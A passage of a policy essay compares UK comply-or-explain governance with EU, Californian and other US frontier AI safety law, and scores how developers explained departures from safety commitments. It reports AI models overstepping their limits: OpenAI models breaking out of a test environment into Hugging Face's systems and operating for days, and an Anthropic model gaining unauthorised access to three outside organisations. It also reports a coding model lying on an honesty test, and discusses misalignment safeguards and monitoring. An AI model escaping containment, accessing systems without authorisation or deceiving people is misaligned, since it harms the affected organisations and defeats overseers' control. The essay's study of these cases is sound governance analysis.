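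If the regulator could only make companies replace vague or inaccurate explanations, boards with good reasons would have little to fear, and investors would get more useful explanations. This would not help minority shareholders of a controlled company, who may understand the founder's reasons but still be unable to outvote her. To help them, the regulator would have to be able to reject even a truthful, detailed reason as inadequate, and the company would then no longer be free to depart from the provision merely by explaining why.

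MacNeil and Li concluded that people had overstated the benefits of the flexibility that self-regulation provides, and that the UK could make the Code part of ordinary company law.

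## What AI law already asks of developers who depart from a code

The European Union already has a regulator that can reject an AI developer's explanation, even if it is truthful and detailed. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has been able to demand evidence from developers, and the Commission can fine those that breach the AI Act. These powers apply whether or not a developer signed the EU Code of Practice. California and other American states let each developer write its own safety framework and then require the developer to follow it. Neither approach is comply-or-explain, although both require developers to explain themselves at some point.

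### Staying outside the EU Code

The AI Act's safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which normally means those above the EU's computation threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reproduces the text on its page *Article 55*. A provider must evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

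These duties are broad, and Article 55 gives providers three ways to show they have met them. They can rely on an approved code of practice. Once a European harmonised standard exists, they can comply with that instead. A provider that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the provider complies. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) points out, signing the Code does not, so the Commission could in principle find that a signatory had broken the law even if it had followed every measure. A developer that signs only part of the Code, as xAI did, cannot rely on the Code for the obligations covered by the parts it did not sign.

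The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail on what it wants from developers outside the Code. Kodama and Chen quote paragraph 95, under which these developers "are expected to explain how the measures they implement ensure compliance". The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the developer compares each measure in an approved code with what it does itself. For example, where the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model, a developer might write that it gives them ten and explain why ten is enough.

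The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they are not legally binding, though they will guide enforcement. A developer could therefore make its case in some other form, but it must still make one because Article 55 is binding.

In paragraph 95, the Commission also warns that developers outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life. Its reason is that the AI Office will know less about how these developers comply and will need more detail, including about later changes to a model. Signatories can expect more trust and possibly lower fines.

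The extra scrutiny is understandable, but it falls on developers with excellent alternatives as well as those with poor ones. UK boards face similar pressure when a proxy adviser's policy is to oppose every long-serving chair. Some AI developers may sign the Code mainly because signing involves less paperwork than defending a different method, even if they think their own is better.

A developer can also argue that the safety duties should not apply to it at all, by giving the Commission evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model poses no systemic risk. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the evidence.

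### What the developer has to prove

Suppose a developer outside the Code gives its evaluators ten business days because a competitor is about to release a similar model. Under a UK-style rule, it could comply by publishing that reason, even if readers found it weak. In the EU, it would have to show that ten days allowed for the testing that Article 55 requires, and the competitor's release date would not help it do so. It could show, for example, that the evaluators had already spent a month on an earlier version, or that they finished every planned test with time to spare.

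The EU procedure therefore requires a showing of equivalence, like the one British law requires of an employer that does not follow an approved health and safety code. Under British law, an employer that fails to prove its case has broken its legal duty. Article 55 obliges a developer to demonstrate its alternative, but it contains no rule that a failed demonstration breaches the underlying duty. The Commission would probably argue that it does, and the EU's courts may have to settle the point.

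Equivalence is also harder to prove for AI than for many workplace hazards. An employer that uses a different guard on a machine can show that a worker's hand does not fit through it. A developer that tests for biological weapons risk by an unusual method has no such simple measure, because experts disagree about how well the standard methods work. The AI Office may find a claim of equivalence just as hard to refute, so a great deal will depend on how much proof it demands.

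A developer might object to a measure in principle, for example because it thinks a minimum number of days is a bad way to secure thorough testing. Some UK and German companies have objected to their governance codes in this way. Under EU AI law, a developer that objects must still show that what it does instead works. That requirement seems reasonable for severe risks, but it gives a developer with a sound criticism and no proven alternative good reason to keep quiet.

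The Code includes exceptions for some foreseeable cases. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories do not have to engage an external evaluator for a new model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". A minor update to a model that evaluators have already examined might qualify. The signatory would then be following the Code rather than departing from it, and would only need to show that the model met the definition.

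### Who sees the explanation

Developers file these explanations with the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents. Article 55 also protects any trade secrets in the explanations. Signatories submit their safety frameworks and reports on individual models through the same platform. A developer may publish its gap analysis, but paragraph 95 does not call for it.

Confidentiality lets developers include details that would be unsafe to publish. An honest account of how a developer protects its model weights would help a thief, and an honest account of its biological testing might be even more dangerous to publish. Because the AI Office can read the full version, it can expect much more detail than the general statements that UK companies often publish.

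But no one else can judge the explanation. Other developers cannot learn from good alternatives to the code, and researchers cannot point out flaws in the developer's reasoning. The public cannot check the regulator either, so if the AI Office accepted a weak gap analysis because it was short of staff, or because the developer was politically important, outsiders might never find out. UK shareholders have often ignored poor explanations, but anyone can read those explanations and complain about them, as academics have done for more than twenty years.

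### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, according to a Future of Life Institute guide to enforcement. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model, impose fines, and require a provider to take measures such as reducing a risk or withdrawing a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

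A provider can be fined for breaking the Act's substantive rules, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, refusing access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The fine for incomplete information matters most for comparison with the UK, where one vague sentence can satisfy the listing rule. If the AI Office asks a developer how it tested a model and receives a similarly vague sentence, it can treat the reply as incomplete, and the developer may be fined.

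The AI Office can also check whether an explanation is true. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the rules for evaluations. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and this access can go beyond what the developer's own staff have. The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would make it harder for the developer to prepare for particular tests.

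The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it considers any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous twelve months. That could rule out some of the best-qualified people, since few organisations know how to test frontier models and developers hire many of them as evaluators.

In urgent cases with prima facie evidence of a breach, the Commission can order interim measures, such as stopping a model's release, before it opens formal proceedings. Otherwise, a developer that faces a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The developer can use this response to defend its alternative, but the explanation is then evidence in a case that the developer may lose.

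In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site for companies, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use these formal powers where discussions are not enough. Unlike the FRC, the AI Office can turn to penalties if persuasion fails, as in Keay's enforcement pyramid.

It may not have enough people to use the pyramid, though. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Only a small number of companies build models with systemic risk, so 36 people could read every gap analysis. It would be much harder for them to test several companies' newest models in depth while those companies release new ones every few months.

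The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The Future of Life Institute observes that this makes other sources of information more important, such as complaints from companies that build products on a model and alerts from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. In his reading, the Office now expects a provider to have prepared its documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with the Code's three chapters. Providers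 of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions to Euractiv. According to its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

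Virkkunen would not name the developers that received safety questions. She said the Commission had not asked every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether non-signatories received more questions, as paragraph 95 warned they might. Mätzler says the additional questions depended on whether a provider's model posed systemic risk, and he does not mention a separate set for non-signatories. Virkkunen's explanation suggests that a developer's existing relationship with the AI Office also mattered. Signatories would probably have closer relationships with the office, but a non-signatory could have one too.

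A developer must answer a formal request from the Commission. Euractiv reports that if the developer does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

The publicly known requests to named companies went to signatories. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

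By late November the Commission had asked them for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had signed the Code, so signing does not protect a developer from detailed questions after something goes wrong.

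Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason may be that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's duties begin when it starts training a model. If the narrower reading prevailed, a developer might not have to explain a dangerous test of an unreleased model to the AI Office, though departing from a safety code could matter most during such tests.

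Even where the Act clearly applies, the Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about evaluation results. The Commission already has the legal right to do much of this checking. But the reported steps up to late November were all requests for information, and developers' written answers also need to be checked.

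### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have trained or begun training a model above the state's computation threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these developers must describe in its published framework, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

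This requirement resembles comply-or-explain, but SB 53 does not name a standard or require developers to follow one. A developer could write that it draws on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, without listing any recommendation it rejected. To find the departures, a reader would have to compare the developer's document with the guidance line by line. Departures are similarly hard to find under South Africa's King IV code, but King IV fixes the principles, whereas SB 53 lets the developer choose the standards and decide what incorporating them means.

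The developer must then do what it promised in its framework. If it promised evaluators twenty business days and allows only ten, it is in breach, whatever its reasons. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and trivial for the largest unless there are many violations.

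A developer that wants to allow only ten days can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is the closest SB 53 comes to the "explain" half of the UK rule, because the developer must give public reasons for the change and no official has to approve them. It also shares the UK rule's weakness, since a developer could write that it had updated its evaluation schedule "to reflect our evolving understanding of best practice", and the law sets no test that this justification would clearly fail.

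The justification still differs from a comply-or-explain statement, because the developer is departing from its own earlier promise and no outside body has set a provision on evaluation time. A developer that cuts its evaluation period from twenty days to ten has to justify the change, but one that promised ten days from the start never has to justify that period, even though its evaluators get the same time. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise little at first.

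The 30-day limit creates another difficulty because it seems to allow a developer to shorten the evaluation period, release a model under the new terms and publish its reasons a few weeks later. Whether a court would accept this might depend on when the change took effect and whether the developer could prove the date. German listed companies must similarly correct their declarations when they change their plans, but somebody else wrote the code they depart from, so readers can see how far the new plan is from the recommended practice.

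One minor provision of SB 53 does work much like comply-or-explain. Developers must publish certain documents, but they may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as they can without revealing the information itself. The legislature set the standard, full publication, and a developer that departs from it must explain why.

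SB 53 also gives California some ways to check whether a developer's account is true. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees who reasonably believe that their company has broken its published safety policy can report this to the authorities, and the law protects them from retaliation. Kodama and Chen add that large developers must give staff responsible for safety an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally, and must send anyone who raises one a monthly update. An employee who helped arrange the evaluation would know whether it lasted ten days or twenty. Shareholders reading a UK annual report have no comparable source inside the company.

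### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 but, according to Kodama and Chen, requires more detailed frameworks from developers. More detail should make breaches easier to identify, but it does not give readers an outside standard. New York also plans more public supervision. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act, she announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and publish annual reports.

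Illinois goes furthest in checking on developers. Its SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who can see a developer's records could confirm how long evaluators had access to a model, which neither the public nor most of the developer's staff could do. But if auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, a weak framework could still pass.

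### The UK, EU and Californian rules compared

The EU column covers a developer of a model with systemic risk that has not signed the Code of Practice.

| | UK Corporate Governance Code | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Provisions written by the FRC | Legal duties in Article 55, with the Code of Practice as a point of comparison | The developer's own framework |
| What the company must explain | Its reasons for each departure from a provision | How its alternative measures meet the legal duties | How it incorporates standards, and why it made any material change to its framework |
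| To whom | Shareholders | The AI Office | The public |
| Whether public | Yes, in the annual report | Not required; filed confidentially | Yes, with permitted redactions |
| Sanction | FCA penalties for a missing or false statement; votes against directors, pressure or share sales for weak reasons | Required changes, withdrawal of the model, or fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework, failing to publish required documents or making false statements; no specific penalty for weak reasons |

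## How AI developers have explained their departures

No AI developer has yet had to comply or explain under a safety code. Several have still explained publicly why they refused the EU Code, did not do what their own frameworks appeared to promise, or rewrote those frameworks. Some volunteered their reasons, while others gave them only after a journalist or a watchdog group asked.

### Declining the EU Code

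On 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU Code of Practice. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). He also thought it could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

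Meta was free to refuse to sign the voluntary Code, and had an obvious reason to if it thought the Code asked for more than the law does. But Kaplan's reported statement did not name the measures he objected to, so readers cannot tell whether he meant the twenty business days for evaluators, the copyright rules or something else. He also did not say how Meta would meet its legal duties without the Code. He gave a principled explanation, in Seidl and colleagues' sense, but specifics would have made it more useful to the people who wrote the Code. Meta may have given the AI Office a much fuller account since then, but such filings are confidential.

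Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, at the end of July 2025. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that other parts of the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach. The European Commission explains that the transparency and copyright chapters, which xAI left out, are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter is only for the few that build the most advanced ones. If the safety chapter had been a separate code, xAI would have had no departure to explain. The company gave no separate reason for refusing the transparency chapter, which mainly offers providers a form for documenting their models.

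Google also had reservations, but it signed the code. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google, announcing its decision on 30 July, warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. A developer can therefore voice disagreement with a code without departing from it.

### Commitments that supposedly did not apply

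In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy that set an unusually precise limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks developers' safety practices, pointed out the violation. The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed SB 53, which was not yet in force.

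xAI's reason was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This isn't absurd, since people mostly ask such a model to write programs and seldom rely on what it tells them about the world. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises developers over their safety commitments, but her objection is sound. And if xAI thought the test was irrelevant to coding models, it could have exempted them in the policy it had published only a week earlier. It later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent.

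OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to an extract published by AllSides (2025). The day after the launch, in a post about its updated framework, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its safety findings "with each frontier model release", a commitment that would cover GPT-4.1 only if it counted as a frontier model.

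OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models and leaves doubtful cases to a group of OpenAI leaders. OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, but a model can do that without creating new dangers. OpenAI's position that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model was therefore defensible, and the omission was more clearly a break with custom than a breach. The position would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published the comparison with earlier models behind it. Some safety results appeared when OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported a score of 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people.

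Google faced a comparable complaint in February 2026. In its framework, it promises a new evaluation when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher's inference that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along is plausible but unproven, and her account is the only source used here for Google's replies.

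All three companies argued that a commitment did not cover the model in question. UK companies do something similar when they read a provision loosely and then claim to comply with it. Under a comply-or-explain rule, each developer could have reported full compliance without giving an explanation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The fullest explanation of this kind concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI's own staff widely use a model at that level, in case the model deceives them or works against their intentions.

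OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, that it had recently realised the wording of this requirement was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and it promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

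Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

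OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework's table of risks uses the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy to describe the harm that a High-risk cyber model might cause. But the next column, which lists the required safeguards, does not repeat the condition. A reader could reasonably think either that the description limits the requirement, or that OpenAI meant to require the safeguards for every model at that level because autonomy is hard to measure.

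Another part of the Preparedness Framework weakens OpenAI's case by listing a model's lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. On this reading, low autonomy is a way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI would have to demonstrate it in a safeguards report. It would have struggled to do so because, as it acknowledged in the system card, it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on rougher substitutes. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and would not be adequate for such a report.

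OpenAI classed the model as High risk for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as enough reason to proceed without the safeguards. The system card describes improved "long-horizon autonomy" in simulated cyberattacks, although that is weaker than the sustained, undirected operation in the framework's definition. OpenAI could have had good reasons for being less cautious about autonomy, such as the low rate of misbehaviour it had seen in internal use. It mentioned that evidence but did not explain why the precautionary approach should apply to cybersecurity and not to autonomy.

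Still, OpenAI volunteered the note when it released the model, before the Midas Project made its allegation public. A developer trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to have drawn attention to the ambiguous sentence. But as the Midas Project argued, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before relying on its own interpretation of it.

### Reaching the "Critical" level

The question came up again in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face. In another article that month, Nolan (2026) reported that the models had operated independently for days, which seemed to be the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found no sign of in February. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now.

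Several experts also thought that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model reaches it if, for example, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for argument, because an alternative test refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models had reached that level. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

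OpenAI disclosed more about a different model, Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had decided on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also described new controls on internet access and a monitoring system that used about a fifth as much computation as the activity being monitored.

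This decision seems to have been costly, and OpenAI explained it much better than its position in February. It gave a date and a cause, described the risks and its response to them, and said what it needed to learn before the largest run could start. But some Astra training continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI kept its promise to halt only if those controls met the Critical standard, and it did not say in the announcement that they did.

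OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, but it was still rewriting the framework when it announced its finding about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, California's Attorney General opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to a Politico report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

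### Rewriting the framework

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, according to Gallagher.

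In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and that it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Gallagher quotes blunter remarks from two of its leaders. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

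Any developer could give Kaplan's reason, so it would be a poor explanation under the FRC's guidance, though it may well be true. Karnofsky's is more informative because outsiders could not have known how the old policy affected the people who had to apply it, and few companies would volunteer that a safety rule had given their staff a motive to understate a danger. If Anthropic's own staff were under pressure when they judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, however, his argument also supports a different remedy, in which the company kept the pause and let someone else make the judgement.

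Anthropic did add some checks. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, external review of those reports, and a roadmap for future safety work. It also has an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

When Anthropic dropped commitments in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it revised the policy rather than breaching it, because it controlled the policy and announced the change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay critical of the new version, credits the company for dropping the commitments openly rather than breaking them silently later. That is fair, but an open revision also removes the standard by which outsiders could have judged the company's later conduct. Anthropic would no longer be breaking a promise to pause if it continued to develop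 a model without safeguards that the 2023 policy would have required.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could reduce its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to rigorously confirm the other release, judge that its own change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. In effect, OpenAI set itself a comply-or-explain rule with stricter conditions than the UK's.

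The same revision removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the risks that the framework covers. OpenAI said that these harms did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to deal with them through its usage policies and misuse investigations. A reader might disagree with the definition but can see why OpenAI made the change and what it planned to do instead. Experts were divided over the revision as a whole.

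Both companies have since separated their own policies from the documents they use to comply with the law. Anthropic published a compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, now its official framework under the same law, describes a level of cyber capability almost identical to "Critical" but omits the promise to halt development. OpenAI undertakes to publish its reasons for material changes to this framework within 30 days. The duty to justify changes therefore seems to cover the documents with the weaker promises, and both companies could rewrite the stronger ones without being legally required to explain why.

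### Scoring the explanations

The table applies the FRC's five criteria to six of these explanations. The marks for Meta and xAI are based on journalists' and critics' reports of the companies' statements.

| Case | Context and background | Convincing rationale | Risks and mitigation | Timescale | Understandable and persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta refuses the EU Code (departure) | No measures named | Legal uncertainty and overreach; no alternative | None | None | Clear, not persuasive |
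| xAI signs one chapter (departure) | Only copyright singled out | Harm to innovation; no alternative | None | None | Clear, not persuasive |
| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 (breach) | Model's purpose only | Limit not meant for coding models | None | None | Clear, not persuasive |
| OpenAI omits GPT-4.1's system card (break with custom) | Model's status only | Not a frontier model | None | None | Clear, partly persuasive |
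| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex (disputed breach) | Wording and intended meaning | Safeguards needed only with autonomy | Risk described; limits of monitoring admitted | Clearer wording promised, no date | Clear, partly persuasive |
| Anthropic drops its pause (revision) | More than two years' experience | Competitors not bound; pressure on staff | Risk reports and external review | Indefinite | Clear, partly persuasive |

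The two longest explanations were the best, and both came in documents that the developers had prepared for publication. The weakest were short statements to the public or the press. Meta and xAI might have written more if a rule had required them to specify a particular measure, an alternative and a date, but UK companies have often ignored a similar request.

The criteria also make OpenAI look better than it should in the Codex case. OpenAI earns a mark under "Risks and mitigation" because it described a risk and admitted the limits of its monitoring, but that admission is also the best evidence that the safeguards were missing. Similarly, a reader can find Anthropic's reasons clear and honest and still think the old policy was safer.

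### Who noticed

Meta and xAI announced their decisions on the EU Code themselves, and Anthropic announced its revision. Outsiders raised all the possible breaches. AI Lab Watch flagged xAI, TechCrunch asked about GPT-4.1, and the Midas Project challenged both Google and OpenAI, although its Codex challenge drew on OpenAI's own note.

These groups work mainly from what developers publish, and they look for failures. A developer that keeps a promise rarely makes the news, and nobody has published a full list of the commitments developers have kept. A handful of cases selected this way cannot show how often developers break their commitments, or whether one company is more reliable than another.

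It is also easier to tell when a precise promise has been broken. AI Lab Watch could compare the model's score with xAI's limit of 50 per cent, whereas OpenAI and its critics could argue for months over a phrase. If xAI had promised only to take honesty into account, it could have released the same model without breaking its promise.

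## Does the case for comply-or-explain hold for frontier AI?

Defenders of comply-or-explain developed their arguments with company boards in mind. Applied to AI developers, their case has five premises:

1. No single set of safety practices suits every developer, or stays right for long.
2. Developers know best when a practice does not fit.
3. A public explanation reaches readers who are able to judge it.
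4. Those readers can impose a cost on a developer whose reasons are poor.
5. If they wrongly accept an explanation, the harm is limited and someone can correct it.

If all five premises hold, developers should be free to depart from a safety code as long as they publish their reasons. Premises 1 and 2 support allowing departures, premises 3 and 4 support leaving the public to judge them, and premise 5 supports tolerating some mistakes. A lawmaker who accepted only premises 1 and 2 might adopt something like the EU's rule, under which a developer may choose another method but must satisfy the AI Office.

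### Premise 1: no set of practices suits everyone for long

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks already vary in how they define levels of risk, how often they test models and what they promise to do about a dangerous one, such as pausing development or deleting its weights. This variation may mean that each developer has chosen what suits it, but it could also mean that nobody knows which choice is best.

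Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that, for most practices, nobody yet knows what works best. They want regulators to begin with broad, binding principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and to write more specific rules as good practice emerges. For years, for example, developers trained models to refuse harmful requests mainly by using people's ratings of the models' answers. Newer research suggests that altering how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better, so a code that had prescribed the older technique would have become outdated.

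Technical thresholds can go out of date just as fast. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improved when it ran for longer before responding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

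Developers also differ in what they release. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot cut off a dangerous user, so a provision about suspending accounts would make no sense for it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes precautions for such models that depend on their abilities. Open-weight models ahead of the best closed models would need outside audits and continuous monitoring, while those well behind would need only simplified evaluation.

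However, Schuett and colleagues would require more than an explanation from developers. They want regulators to watch closely how each developer meets the principles, perhaps from inside its offices, and to correct practices that fall short. A developer could choose how to reduce risk, but could not leave the risk high and simply explain why. Premise 1 therefore justifies letting developers choose their methods, but not their aims. UK boards have much the same freedom, since they may depart from provisions but not from principles.

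Some methods are also settled enough for a rule. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can already specify what information developers should report about their models and how they should handle reports of ordinary software flaws. For the many methods that remain unsettled, comply-or-explain has an advantage over principles alone. If a code recommends giving evaluators twenty business days, readers can compare that figure with what a developer did, which they can't do with a principle of "adequate testing". If the figure is wrong, developers can depart from it without waiting for anyone to amend the code.

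### Premise 2: developers know best when a practice does not fit

Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to their models. A developer that wants to shorten an evaluation knows how much the new model differs from the last one, and an outsider usually does not.

But the companies that most need a constraint may be the least willing to accept it. In *Do Heterogeneous Firms Select Their Right "Size" of Corporate Governance Arrangements?* (2016), the legal scholar Michal Barzuza challenged the common belief that companies choose the governance that suits them. A company needs strong internal checks when outside pressure on its managers is weak, but weak outside pressure also gives those managers little reason to adopt the checks.

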